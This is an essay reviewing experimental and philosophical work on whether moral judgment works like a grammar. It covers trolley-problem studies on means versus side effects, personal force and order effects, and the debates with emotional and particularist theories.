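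Some people also seem to have learned the distinction from books. Approval rose from 53% for Ned to 78% for Oscar among people who had studied moral philosophy, but only from 57% to 70% among everyone else. Hauser and colleagues reported that exposure to moral philosophy made no significant difference, but they tested this on people who had judged both cases in one session, and only 5.8% of those people gave two different answers. However, people who already care about such distinctions may be more likely to take a philosophy course.

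That 5.8% is awkward for the theory, because people who have a rule that separates Ned from Oscar should apply it when they see both. Hauser and colleagues think that two such similar stories in a row lead people to repeat their answer. This is the first of several results that defenders of a moral grammar can explain by saying that performance is masking competence, and here they have some independent support. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) tested violations as varied as theft, pollution and flag-burning. When people rated how wrong each act was, they judged a harm caused as a side effect less wrong for only about half of the violations. When they had to choose which of two acts was worse, they judged the side effect less wrong for every violation tested. People can evidently see the difference when they have to compare, even if they can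 ignore it when answering a yes-or-no question.

In a 2012 notice, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had committed research misconduct, including fabricating and falsifying data, in federally funded experiments with monkeys. The notice did not cover the trolley papers.

### Three principles and 32 scenarios

A companion study looked for patterns more systematically. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used 32 scenarios, two of them controls, and analyzed the answers of 332 people who completed them all. People rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, six for each of three principles:

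- The action principle: harm caused by an action is worse than equal harm caused by an omission.
- The intention principle: harm intended as a means is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect.
- The contact principle: harm caused by touching the victim is worse than equal harm caused without touching.

In one set of four cases, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, and the man's body slows a runaway boxcar. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever that would have held him up. Frank pushes the man off by hand. Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle, with Frank the contact principle, and with Dennis the intention principle.

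All 18 pairs differed in the expected direction, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one, a contact pair. After the ratings, Cushman and colleagues showed people side-by-side pairs that they had judged differently and asked them to explain why.

| Principle | Average difference within a pair, on the 7-point scale | Gave a sufficient justification | Said they were unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference |
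|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.26 to 1.69 | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact | 0.10 to 1.07 | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Intention | 0.24 to 1.12 | 32% | 22% | 17% |

In five of the six intention pairs, the two cases differed by half a point or less. The effect is modest but consistent, and it appears among people who judged both cases in a pair.

Cushman and colleagues use the word "principle" for any single factor that consistently changes people's judgments, and they explicitly assume nothing about what happens in the mind. Their results are therefore good evidence of a pattern in people's judgments, but don't establish whether anyone has a mental rule that produces it.

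### What people can say about their verdicts

The table shows that most people could state the action principle. About four in five justifications were sufficient, and nearly all of these cited the principle itself. People may have worked it out only when asked, but this still seems quite unlike English contraction, where fluent speakers don't know what rule they are following.

People could often name physical contact too, but some then rejected it as a reason. One participant admitted to having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing." Cushman and colleagues infer that contact influences people's intuitions, but that people dislike this influence when they notice it on reflection. Only the results for the intention principle roughly match Mikhail's theory. People draw the distinction, but most can't explain it, and quite a few take their judgments back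 or invent facts about the story. Cushman and colleagues therefore argue that several systems produce moral judgments, and they contrast this with Mikhail's proposal of a single mechanism that works somewhat like the analysis of syntax.

The larger web study had similar results. Hauser and colleagues coded the explanations of 597 people who had approved of Denise's act but not Frank's. They counted a justification as sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference between the cases and based the judgment on it, which is a lenient standard. They excluded 267 answers that were blank or relied on made-up assumptions, such as that a body can't stop a train. Of the remaining 330 people, 30% gave a sufficient justification. The figure was 41% for people who had read moral philosophy and 27% for the others.

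So few people had judged the Ned and Oscar cases differently that Hauser and colleagues followed up an average of about 20 weeks later with people who had seen only one, asking them about the other. Of the 207 who replied, 33% permitted Oscar's act but not Ned's. After coders set aside unclear explanations, 23 remained, and three of those were sufficient.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that only double effect can account for the judgments of people who distinguished Ned from Oscar. But these people gave their two answers months apart. Some of them may have changed their minds, in which case they had no principle to report. The study has no figure for how many people answer the same question differently after 20 weeks, and without one it's hard to tell how many of the 33% were following a principle.

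Most people probably can't state a means principle that fits their verdicts, but this alone doesn't show that they have an unconscious one. Most of us also can't say why one face looks friendlier than another, which doesn't by itself show that we follow a rule about faces.

### The means or the push?

Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. People judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. The average difference was 0.87 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread around their average) when different people judged the two versions, and 0.57 when the same people judged both.

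These averages combine two quite different kinds of experiment. In some, as with Denise and Frank, the agent touches the victim in the means version but not in the side-effect version. In others, contact doesn't differ. Feltz and May analyzed them separately:

| Type of study | With a difference in contact | Without a difference in contact |
|---|---|---|
| Different people judge each version, on a scale | 0.99 standard deviations | 0.41 standard deviations |
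| The same people judge both versions, on a scale | 0.71 standard deviations | 0.24 standard deviations |

Studies with yes-or-no questions gave a similar result. Without a difference in contact, the odds of permitting the act were 2.18 times as high for a side effect as for a means. At that ratio, if half of the participants permit a harm as a means, about 69% permit it as a side effect. With contact, the printed ratio is 19.48, which can't be right because it lies outside its own margin of error. A one-digit typo would explain it, and the corrected ratio would be about 7.

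So the distinction still matters when nobody touches anyone, but much less. Individual studies disagree, most of all about Loop Track. Mikhail found a gap of 14 points between Loop Track and Man-in-Front, and Hauser and colleagues found a gap of 16. But Feltz and May also list a study by Zimmerman in which 89% approved in both cases, and an unpublished study by May in which 77% did. They think most of the failures to find a difference come from samples that were too small, which is plausible because the original difference takes hundreds of people to detect reliably.

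In defense of double effect, Feltz and May suggest that contact might affect people's judgments by drawing attention to the fact that the agent is using someone as a means. Contact wouldn't then be the reason for the judgment, just as you need to open your eyes to see that an apple is red, but having them open isn't your reason for calling it red. People would have the principle all along but overlook some of the cases it covers. Feltz and May point out that this would require changing the theory, since supporters of double effect don't usually think the distinction is so hard to notice.

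An average can also hide differences between people. If half of the participants cared a lot about the distinction and the other half not at all, the average would show a moderate effect that matched no one. Such a split would be a particular problem for a *universal* moral grammar, and the combined data can't rule it out.

Contact may be the wrong factor. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested four ways for Joe to get a workman off a footbridge and into a train's path. Joe could push him by hand, push him with a pole, open a trapdoor with a switch next to the workman, or open it with a switch from far away. Each participant rated one version. Participants rated pushing with a pole about as bad as pushing by hand, and standing nearby no worse than acting from a distance. Their ratings depended on whether Joe's own muscles supplied the force that moved the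 workman, which Greene and colleagues call personal force. A story about lightening an overloaded speedboat gave the same result. On a scale from 1 to 7, where lower is worse, shoving a passenger overboard by hand averaged 2.28 and doing it with an oar 2.33, but speeding up so that the passenger fell off averaged 3.3.

In another experiment, 366 people each judged one of four cases. Two were Loop Track and Man-in-Front. In the other two, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will turn the train, and a man is standing in the way. In one, Joe runs across knowing he will knock the man off, and in the other he deliberately pushes the man off to clear the way. The deliberate push got lower ratings than the other three cases, which did not differ significantly from each other. So personal force made no significant difference when the harm was a side effect, and neither did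 using a man as a means when there was no personal force.

Greene and colleagues then went back to the 2006 study and sorted its 19 scenarios about harmful actions in the same way. The average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

| | With personal force | Without personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.53 | 4.25 |

The difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is 1.61 points with personal force and 0.67 without it. The smaller difference was also statistically significant, so these data don't support the idea that intention matters only when combined with personal force. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) later accepted that harm as a means still has a relatively weak effect without personal force. He also notes that people recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, which is a puzzle for his own view because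 pulling a trigger is more like flipping a switch than like pushing.

Greene and colleagues suggest that moral judgment draws on the system people use to plan their own movements, so the thought of hurting someone with one's own muscles to reach a goal triggers an alarm. They contrast this with Mikhail's theory, in which people represent goals much as a legal system does and muscular force has no special role. Mikhail could answer that a push adds further batteries to the act. That explains why pushing someone is judged worse than flipping a switch, but not why Loop Track, where one battery is a means, was as acceptable in this experiment as Man-in-Front, where no battery is.

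An alarmed reaction to violence can't fully explain these judgments either. DeScioli and colleagues included violations such as theft and pollution, where nobody pushes anyone, and people still thought it worse to do these things as a means. This sensitivity to means seems to extend beyond bodily harm, which fits a general principle better than it fits a reaction to shoving.

### Moving the train or moving the victim

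Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, proposed another explanation, which they call intervention myopia. They argued that people focus on whatever the agent interferes with. If the agent diverts the train, people think about where it could go and compare five deaths with one. If the agent moves the victim, people compare that person's life with that person's death and pay less attention to the five.

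In their first experiment, 56 students in Göttingen said whether someone should act in four dilemmas, about a train, a bomb in a restaurant, a virus and a torpedo. One group judged versions in which the person could redirect the threat, for example by throwing the bomb onto a patio where one guest was sitting. The other group judged versions in which the person could only redirect the victims, for example by throwing a guest onto the bomb. The first group tended to recommend acting and the second did not, a very large difference (1.71 standard deviations).

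Victims whom the agent moves are also used as a means, so double effect predicts much the same result. In the second experiment, Waldmann and Dieterich tried to separate the two explanations. They told 123 students about a train that is about to hit a bus with ten passengers. The students rated, from 1 to 6, whether an employee should prevent this if doing so would seriously harm two passengers in another bus. The average rating was 4.85 when the train would go onto a side track and hit the second bus as a side effect. It was 4.74 when the side track looped back, so that the second bus was needed to stop the train, and 3.73 when the employee would push that bus into the train's path. Using the two people as a means seemed to make no difference unless someone moved them.

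This experiment also tests the reply that people don't notice that Loop Track involves using someone as a means. Waldmann and Dieterich told the students that the train would reach the ten passengers if the other bus weren't there, and they included a drawing. This should have made the role of the other bus harder to overlook, yet approval hardly fell. But with only about 40 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the usual size. Feltz and May calculated that the true difference between the loop and the ordinary side track could be anywhere from 0.33 standard deviations opposite to the predicted direction to 0.54 in the predicted direction.

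Greene's team and Waldmann and Dieterich both suspect that wording caused the difference Hauser and colleagues found between Ned and Oscar. Ned's story refers to a "heavy object" on the track and then reveals that "the heavy object is a man," while in Oscar's story the object is just an object. Readers may dislike seeing a man described as an object, which could have lowered approval for Ned. A defender of the double effect explanation can argue that the wording only makes it obvious that the man is a means. An experimenter could settle this by describing the man in Oscar's story in equally degrading terms. The difference should disappear if the wording caused it and remain if people apply double effect.

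### The order of the questions

Judgments of these cases also depend on what people have just read. Loop Track is based on the Loop case, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson invented to cast doubt on double effect. Turning the train in Loop can seem permissible even though the rescue depends on hitting the man. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that people approve of turning the train in Loop less often if they have just read Footbridge than if they have just read Bystander. They conclude that intuitions about Loop are poor evidence for or against any moral principle. This also affects Mikhail's theory, which relies on loop cases to separate means from everything else.

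Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, argue that order changes people's judgment of an act only if they normally accept it and have just considered one they reject. Their own experiment largely confirmed this. Approval of Bystander falls when it follows Footbridge, but the reverse order does not raise approval of Footbridge. Perhaps people who have just refused to kill one person to save five feel that they ought to be consistent. If so, they are following a simpler rule than double effect, which would distinguish the two cases.

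In a 2012 study that Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) summarize, the order in which professional philosophers judged pairs of moral dilemmas affected their answers at least as much as it affected other people's. The study included about 270 philosophers, according to Schwitzgebel's 2013 blog post *How subtly do philosophers analyze*.

Defenders can attribute order effects to performance rather than competence. On this view, an earlier story interferes with the next judgment, just as an odd sentence can start to sound normal after several readings without any change in the reader's grammar. Hauser and colleagues guarded against this by comparing only first answers. But if interference is the cause, time to think should help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in 2015 by making some participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case. The order effects were just as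 large, including among people who knew the trolley problem, said they already had a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on the issue.

### When is a verdict only a slip?

A theory of moral competence has to allow for some mistakes, because people misread stories, get tired and hurry. But if researchers treat every answer that fits the principle of double effect as evidence of competence and every other answer as a mistake, no distribution of answers could count against the theory.

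Feltz and May note that a skeptic might also appeal to performance error, dismissing the small effect of harming someone as a means without contact and saying that real moral competence consists of a reaction to violence. Each side would then be explaining away the data it dislikes. To decide between them, researchers would have to identify the factor said to distort the verdicts, measure it separately from those verdicts, and predict what happens when it changes.

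Greene and colleagues corrected for one such factor. People may secretly doubt that a man's body can stop a train, whatever the story says, so after each dilemma the researchers asked how likely the plan was to turn out as described, better, or worse. In the footbridge experiment, people who expected worse outcomes gave lower ratings, so this doubt may well be a genuine performance factor, though some people may have made up their doubts to justify a verdict. But correcting for it did not make the results fit double effect. Personal force still influenced the ratings, and Loop Track still looked no worse than Man-in-Front.

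The language in which people read a dilemma may also affect their judgment. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) tested 105 students in Italy on Bystander and Footbridge, some in Italian and some in a foreign language they were studying. Approval of pushing the man was 12.8% in Italian and 40% in English or German, while approval of turning the train did not differ significantly. Both groups answered an everyday question about travel equally well, so the foreign-language group had probably understood the stories. Chinese students reading in English showed a smaller shift of the same kind.

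A person's moral knowledge does not change because a questionnaire is in German, so the result is a good illustration of how performance can differ from competence. Geipel and colleagues suggest that a foreign language makes it harder to access one's knowledge of norms. They also asked the Chinese students how distressed they felt, and found that the foreign language reduced distress in both dilemmas but that this did not account for the change in verdicts. A defender of moral grammar can fairly cite this study to show that people sometimes fail to apply a prohibition they know. But the study is not evidence about whether the prohibition is the one Mikhail proposes, since almost any theory on which people object to pushing is compatible with the same explanation.

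The "in order to" questions could test the performance reply for Loop Track. If people correctly answer that Ned turned the train in order to hit the man and still approve, inattention can't explain their approval. If defenders then appeal to another unmeasured factor, the hypothesis no longer makes predictions about this case.

### A rule of double effect or a general sense of intention?

Even if people are somewhat more opposed to harm as a means than as a side effect, as the combined data suggest, they might still have no moral rule about means and side effects. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction also changes people's nonmoral judgments, and that it affects moral judgment mainly through how intentional the harm seems. The difference between actions and omissions affects moral judgment mainly through judgments about what caused the harm.

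On Cushman and Young's account, people condemn Ned more than Oscar because they think Ned hit the man more intentionally. They say people tell means from side effects using the same general understanding of others' actions that lets them follow a recipe or a football match. In Mikhail's model, people also work out the agent's intentions before applying a deontic rule, but the rules include double effect with all its conditions. Cushman and Young's explanation needs a much simpler moral principle, that intended harm is worse than unintended harm.

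The trolley percentages can't be used to choose between these accounts, because both predict that more people will approve of Oscar's action than Ned's. The accounts differ in how much specifically moral knowledge a person would need, and so in how much a child would have to learn or be born with.

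## Does judging new cases require a grammar?

Mikhail's argument for moral grammar needs much less from the laboratory than double effect does. In steps, it goes like this:

1. People can judge an unlimited number of acts that are new to them.
2. Memory is finite, so nobody has a verdict in store for each of these acts.
3. The verdicts aren't random. They are fairly stable, and other people can often predict them.
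4. The best explanation is that a limited set of rules, applied to mental representations of acts, produces the verdicts.
5. People therefore have a moral grammar.

Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, classifies this argument as an inference to the best explanation, so it isn't a proof. A critic can accept that people judge new acts in a stable way and still reject the conclusion by finding something other than rules that explains those judgments equally well. Mikhail words the argument more strongly in his 2011 book, writing that without a system of rules, people's ability to judge new cases, and our ability to predict what they will say, "would be inexplicable."

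### What is unlimited about moral judgment?

Memory is finite, but the word "unlimited" is ambiguous because it can describe either a system's inputs or its outputs.

The rules of syntax can produce unlimited output because some of them apply to their own results. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, defends the linguistic analogy overall but doubts that moral rules do anything similar. People can, however, represent actions without limit, because an action can contain smaller actions and be part of larger ones. Taking the coffee out of the fridge, for example, can be part of making coffee, which can be part of welcoming visitors. But people build these representations whether or not they are going to judge anybody, and moral judgment then adds one of a handful of verdicts.

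A mind that sorted acts by a few properties, such as whether someone got hurt and whether the agent meant it, could judge any number of new acts without combining anything. Similarly, a kitchen scale can weigh small objects that nobody has weighed before, without containing a list of objects, because it responds only to weight.

Kürthy also points out that people reach the judgments "ungrammatical" and "forbidden" in different ways. When someone hears an ungrammatical sentence, their analysis fails because the words don't fit together under the rules. When someone judges that Ian may not throw the man off the bridge, they have completed their analysis of the act, and the purpose of that analysis is to reach a verdict such as "forbidden."

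Mikhail concedes part of this in *Chomsky and Moral Philosophy* (2017), where he allows that morality, as distinct from the systems people use to represent actions, may not be an infinite combinatorial system as language is. For the same reason, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in his lecture slides *A Linguistic Analogy*, recommends separating the claim that people follow moral rules they can't state from the claim that they can judge infinitely many plans. The first could be true even if the number of plans they can judge is very large but finite.

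Hauser has been more ambitious. Hauser and colleagues compare movements such as lifting an elbow or flexing a knee to phonemes, the individually meaningless sounds that make up words. These movements combine into a blow to someone's face or a step in a dance, and eventually into the *Nutcracker* or the American Civil War. The parts stay distinct, unlike red and white paint, which blend into pink. In his lectures, Hauser (2008) instead describes an open-ended range of moral rules that cultures can build, alongside their languages, music and tools. Societies may well be able to invent new rules in this way, but that ability is different from a person's ability to judge new acts.

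The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied to the comparison with phonemes in a commentary, *Resisting the Linguistic Analogy* (2008). He agrees that people need a combinatorial system to categorize actions, but he thinks this system isn't specific to morality. Psychopaths can tell that someone is causing pain on purpose, but they seem to lack the attitude that this is wrong. Hauser and colleagues haven't shown that this attitude has any parts to combine.

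Morality may have some recursion too, though. If stealing is wrong, it is usually also wrong to help someone steal, to pay someone to help, and to threaten someone into paying. A rule like "it is wrong to help someone do wrong" takes one verdict as its input and returns another, much as a rule of syntax can put a sentence inside a sentence. Lawyers deal with such chains when they decide who counts as an accomplice. This is a closer parallel with grammar than the *Nutcracker* is, but it covers only a small part of morality and doesn't help explain why people judge Bystander and Footbridge differently.

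A weaker version of the argument therefore still holds, and it is roughly the one Kürthy defends. People can still judge new acts however strange they are, so they must be responding to abstract features that these acts share with familiar ones, and something in the mind must connect those features to verdicts. Kürthy calls these connections principles. They don't have to be rules of combination, so "grammar" implies more structure than they need to have.

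### A rule that fits and a rule in the head

Principles can also predict people's judgments without being anywhere in their minds. In another commentary on Hauser and colleagues, *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy Inside and Out* (2008), the philosopher Ron Mallon separates the external project of finding principles that match people's judgments from the internal project of finding the mechanisms that produce those judgments.

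Mallon borrows an example about the principle of double effect from the philosopher Shaun Nichols. Perhaps one system in the mind compares an action's good and bad effects, and another reacts to intended harm. Neither system would contain the principle, but together they would produce verdicts that fit it. Agreement among thousands of people can't rule this out, because they could all share two mechanisms as easily as one. Mallon concludes that there is "simply no evidence" for a specialized moral faculty, although he accepts that much of what lies behind moral judgment may be innate.

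Brain damage could provide more direct evidence. If some mechanism were used only for moral judgment, an injury might destroy it and leave the rest of the mind intact. Prinz knew of no such case in the clinical literature. Psychopaths look like the best candidates, but they also have trouble recognizing emotions in faces and voices, and they tend to make more errors on maze tasks.

It is also unclear which judgments a moral grammar should explain. In some trolley experiments, people preferred to save friends and relatives over strangers. Mallon asks us to suppose that evolution has given people a mechanism that makes a death seem worse the more closely the victim is related to them. Rawls would have set its effects aside, because he wanted only considered judgments, the ones people make calmly and with nothing to gain. But a psychologist studying the mechanism can't ignore this favoritism,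 even when analyzing the judgments it produces about strangers.

Martin uses similar evidence against Mikhail. People favor their kin, the young and members of their own group, and men and women judge some cases differently. Martin argues that either Mikhail's grammar has the wrong rules or a grammar is the wrong model. Mikhail could probably accept that some of the rules are wrong, since he calls his description provisional and a grammar could include a rule about kinship. Adding a rule for every new finding would be harder to defend, because the model would then only be a record of the judgments people have made so far.

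The claim that people's verdicts are stable and predictable is weaker for morality than for language. In a review of Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Phelan notes that linguists can usually start from their own sense of what is grammatical because other speakers nearly always share it. But Mikhail's participants split almost evenly over Loop Track. Mikhail treats the more common answer to each case as the considered judgment, so if a few participants had answered differently, the theory would have had to explain the opposite verdict.

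If half of all English speakers accepted a sentence and the other half rejected it, a linguist would suspect two dialects. One could explain the split over Loop Track the same way. Each half of the participants might be following a good rule of its own, but then the rule that Mikhail needs for this case isn't universal.

### Other ways to reach a new case

Prinz thinks that moral judgments are made of emotions. People have lasting sentiments toward kinds of action, such as stealing, which dispose them to feel angry at others who steal and guilty if they steal themselves. When they encounter a new act, they categorize it, and if they already have a sentiment toward that kind of act, they feel the anger or guilt. The judgment consists of this feeling together with the representation of the act. A person who hates theft could extend that hatred to the theft of passwords without a new rule.

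Some experimenters have tried to show that feelings change moral judgments by inducing a feeling unrelated to the act being judged. Stich (2008) describes a study by Wheatley and Haidt (2005), who hypnotized people to feel disgust whenever they read the word "often" or "take." Participants judged behavior much more severely when the description contained their assigned word. But the effect of such unrelated disgust is small at best. In 2015, Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they corrected for apparent publication bias.

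Hauser, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and their colleagues tested six patients with damage to frontal areas of the brain that bring emotion into decisions. The patients judged several dilemmas as other people do. But more often than other people, they approved of highly repugnant acts that involved personal contact and would lead to a much better outcome.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of Hauser's own view, in which emotion only follows the verdict, because damage to the emotional system changed some verdicts. They also fit poorly with Prinz's theory, although he could reply that the patients had enough emotion left to judge the easier cases. Butterfill thinks the evidence as a whole conflicts with both the view that emotions entirely determine moral intuitions and the view that they don't influence them at all.

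In Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, a fast emotional response tends to support prohibitions, while slower reasoning tends to support saving the greater number. On this account, people can judge new cases because an act with the right features triggers the emotional response even if nobody has seen such an act before, and they can reason about the rest. Kürthy objects that dividing the mind into two processes doesn't provide the concepts needed to explain how people appraise an act. Greene has since tried to specify which features trigger the response, most notably the use of one's own muscles, but the more detail he adds, the more his theory will resemble a set of rules.

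Hauser and colleagues thought that the cases of Ned and Oscar counted against emotional theories, because both men do nothing more upsetting than throw a switch. In a footnote, they report an answer from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. If the man on the side track jumped clear, it would be bad news in Ned's case, because Ned needs the man's body to slow the train, but good news in Oscar's, because the heavy object would still be there to slow it. People who imagine this might therefore feel differently about the two cases without applying any principle about means and side effects.

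In the dyadic model proposed by the psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues, people judge an act by its similarity to a mental template of a typical wrong, in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. The more closely the act matches the template, the more they condemn it. People recognize birds in a similar way, and find a robin a better example than a penguin. One advantage of this model over Mikhail's deontic rules is that it predicts degrees of wrongness.

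But whether an act is similar to the template depends on which features are compared. In Bystander, Hank knowingly causes the death of a man who has his back turned, which sounds close to the template. To explain why most people judge this permissible, Gray would have to say that the death isn't intended in the relevant way, or that saving five people makes the act look less like a typical harm. The model therefore needs much of the same analysis of intentions and consequences as Mikhail's, even though it replaces the deontic rules that he applies afterward.

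Cushman and Young's results suggest that people might also judge new cases using general reasoning about causes and minds, plus the simple principle that intended harm is worse than unintended harm. This would still involve a rule, but hardly a system of rules. On each of these accounts, people apply something finite to new acts, so their ability to judge new acts can't by itself show which account is right.

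### What has to come before the feeling

Defenders of moral grammar answer emotional theories with the good point that an emotion has to respond to something. Someone who sees a figure crouching over a body must work out whether the figure is a murderer or a paramedic before feeling outrage. In *A Science of Morality?*, a critical notice of Hauser's *Moral Minds*, Browne compares this to being shocked at what someone says. The shock seems immediate, but you must first have worked out what the sentence means.

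Prinz accepts this, saying that only "a straw version" of an emotional theory would leave out the analysis of the action. His own theory begins with that analysis. The reply therefore refutes a position that hardly anyone holds, and the remaining dispute is about what kind of analysis it is.

People laugh at jokes they have never heard before, and getting a joke can take a lot of analysis of what people believed and intended. We wouldn't conclude from this that people have a grammar of humor, or that they understand beliefs and intentions through a special faculty for jokes. Butterfill makes a similar point about ordinary disgust, which can also depend on a complex analysis of a situation.

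Mallon's commentary helps show the limits of the reply. Hauser and colleagues use "action analysis" to cover both describing an act and applying moral principles to that description. An emotional response to an act requires the description, but people describe actions all the time without judging them, using what they know about the world and other minds. A moral faculty could be responsible only for applying the principles, and the reply gives no reason to think that people do this before they feel the emotion.

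However, if people reliably feel worse about harm as a means than about harm as a side effect, theorists who explain moral judgment by emotion still have to explain why. One could write down the conditions under which the feeling occurs, and the result would be a principle in Kürthy's sense. Prinz and Hauser would then mainly disagree about whether someone without the feeling could reach the same verdict, and whether the principle is innate and specific to morality. Considering how many acts are possible will not settle these disagreements.

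### How far is morality like grammar?

The best-known critique of the linguistic analogy is a 2007 article by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob. They asked whether moral competence works as a separate module, whether it has a grammatical structure, and whether cultural differences come from parameters. They concluded that concepts from grammar are of limited value for studying morality. Prinz and Mallon each published a commentary the following year, and the three critiques have a lot in common.

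One objection is that people change their moral views in response to arguments. Someone may stop eating meat after reading a book about farming, but no book will make "Frank is more foolish than Joe's" sound right. Prinz mentions religious conversion and feminist consciousness-raising as ways adults acquire new values. He sees no fundamental difference between learning a second morality and a first, whereas adults usually struggle to learn a second language. People also often think that anyone with a different morality is mistaken, but they don't fight over differences in word order.

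Another objection is that almost any belief can affect a moral judgment. Psychologists call a mental system encapsulated if it can use only certain kinds of information. Grammar seems to be encapsulated, since "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is well formed whatever you believe about ideas. But your verdict on Bystander might well change if you learned that the man on the side track had tied the other five to the rails. Hauser and colleagues themselves say that most people have no ready intuitions about stem cell research because they don't know the relevant details, and that people want to know who would be affected before they decide.

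Moral dilemmas can also leave people torn after they have decided. You can conclude that Hank should turn the train and still feel that he owes something to the dead man's family. You may be unsure whether a sentence is English, but once you decide, you don't feel that anyone is owed anything.

Defenders can answer some of this by separating the description of an act from the rules that apply to it. Learning who tied up the five people changes what you think is happening on the tracks, and everyone agrees that describing the act draws on general knowledge. Mallon grants that the application of moral principles might be encapsulated even if the description isn't.

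Defenders of the hypothesis can also distinguish an intuition from a considered belief. Browne imagines a utilitarian who rejects double effect on principle but still struggles with an intuitive attachment to it. The moon looks larger near the horizon even to astronomers, and the intuition against throwing the man may persist in the same way. But this defense reduces what moral grammar explains. When someone's intuition and final judgment differ, the grammar explains only the intuition, and we would need another theory to explain the judgment.

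Dwyer and Hauser replied to Dupoux and Jacob in 2008, accusing them in the title of throwing out the baby, the bathwater and the bathtub. They defended the analogy as a guide to research and argued that the critics were discarding it too soon. Dupoux and Jacob titled their rejoinder "Sounding the Retreat?"

That title is partly fair. Hauser and colleagues had already described a weak version of the analogy, in which it matters little whether morality works like language as long as linguistics helps researchers find useful questions. Differences between morality and language can't refute this version, because it doesn't predict any similarities. It has been quite fruitful, since few people would have drawn act trees or tested the presumption of innocence without it. But research can be fruitful even if the idea that inspired it is false, so this success is not evidence for a moral grammar.

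Hauser and colleagues argue that morality and language both have an innate basis, follow unconscious rules, combine representations and can break down selectively. Prinz objects that vision and the control of movement also have these features, so one could equally well speak of a "vision analogy." Kürthy replies that the language analogy has an advantage because language involves both producing and understanding sentences, much as morality involves both deciding what to do and judging what someone else has done. A psychologist who started from vision might not think to separate these two tasks.

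### Does describing a moral sense justify it?

Philosophers raised an older objection to Rawls soon after *A Theory of Justice* appeared. R. M. Hare complained in 1973 that Rawls was making the truth of a moral theory depend on what people happen to think. Peter Singer argued the following year that many of our considered judgments may come from discarded religious systems, or from customs that once helped a group to survive. If so, we might do better to drop them than to look for principles that fit them. Thomas Nagel argued that morality differs from language in this respect. If native speakers all agree that a sentence is English, it is English, but an act that everyone condemns may still not be wrong.

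Mikhail answers that these critics have misread what Rawls was comparing with grammar. According to Phelan, Mikhail's replies rest on reading *A Theory of Justice* as mainly a work of moral psychology rather than a theory of what is right. On this reading, Rawls wanted to describe the sense of justice before asking whether its principles are justified. A moral grammarian can therefore describe people's intuitions without claiming that they are correct, just as a scientist can describe how people see depth without claiming that they always see it accurately.

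According to the summary of a 2024 talk at the University of Oslo, Mikhail also argues that Nagel overlooks the difference between competence and performance. People may agree in condemning an act because they share a prejudice or a false belief, and their agreement wouldn't show that the judgment reflects their moral competence. The philosopher David Enoch thinks Mikhail underestimates the force of some of the criticisms. The Oslo speaker argued that both of them are right and that the debate has mixed up descriptive and normative questions.

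The appeal to competence helps with prejudice, but it doesn't remove Nagel's contrast between language and morality. A speaker's competence in English largely settles what is correct in that speaker's English. But a person with no false beliefs and no stake in the outcome could still sensibly ask whether their sense of right and wrong is mistaken.

Browne uses the principle of double effect as an example. Suppose every morality people could find intuitive includes this principle. Reformers who ignored it when writing laws would meet popular resistance, and utilitarian parents would struggle to persuade their children to reject it. This wouldn't show that the principle is correct, and Browne notes that Hauser doesn't say whether intuition or argument should give way when the two conflict.

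Hauser and colleagues come closest to an answer when they discuss euthanasia. They describe an American Medical Association policy under which a doctor may withdraw life support from a dying patient but may not give a lethal overdose. The policy fits the common intuition that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, yet many doctors find the distinction meaningless. Hauser and colleagues think intuition should not always be followed, but that ignoring it altogether would be a mistake.

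None of this counts against moral grammar as a psychological hypothesis. But it does mean that someone could "generalize correctly" to new cases either by judging them as other people would or by judging them as one ought to, and the argument for moral grammar is only about the first.

### Judging without principles

Moral particularists, above all Jonathan Dancy, deny that moral judgment has the kind of principles Mikhail is looking for. They hold that no finite set of principles determines what is right in every case. John McDowell, whose work helped inspire particularism, argued in 1979 that however carefully someone writes a moral code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. In his view, a good person can see what such a case requires but can't reduce this ability to rules.

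Dancy's main argument is that the same fact can count in favor of an act in one situation and not in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to give it back to them, but not once you find out that they stole it from a library. One could add an exception for stolen goods, but that may have exceptions too, for instance if the library had stolen the book from your friend's grandmother. Dancy doubts that the list of exceptions would ever be complete.

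Mikhail contrasts particularism with his own view that nobody could judge new cases so predictably without principles. Particularists can respond by pointing to concepts like "game." Most of us can tell whether a new activity is a game, and we usually agree, although philosophers have had great trouble finding a definition that covers chess, tag and solitaire.

Particularism is mainly a view about what makes acts right or wrong, while Mikhail's view is about the mental processes people use to judge them. People could follow simple rules even if moral truth were too complicated for any rules to capture, though their judgments would then often be wrong.

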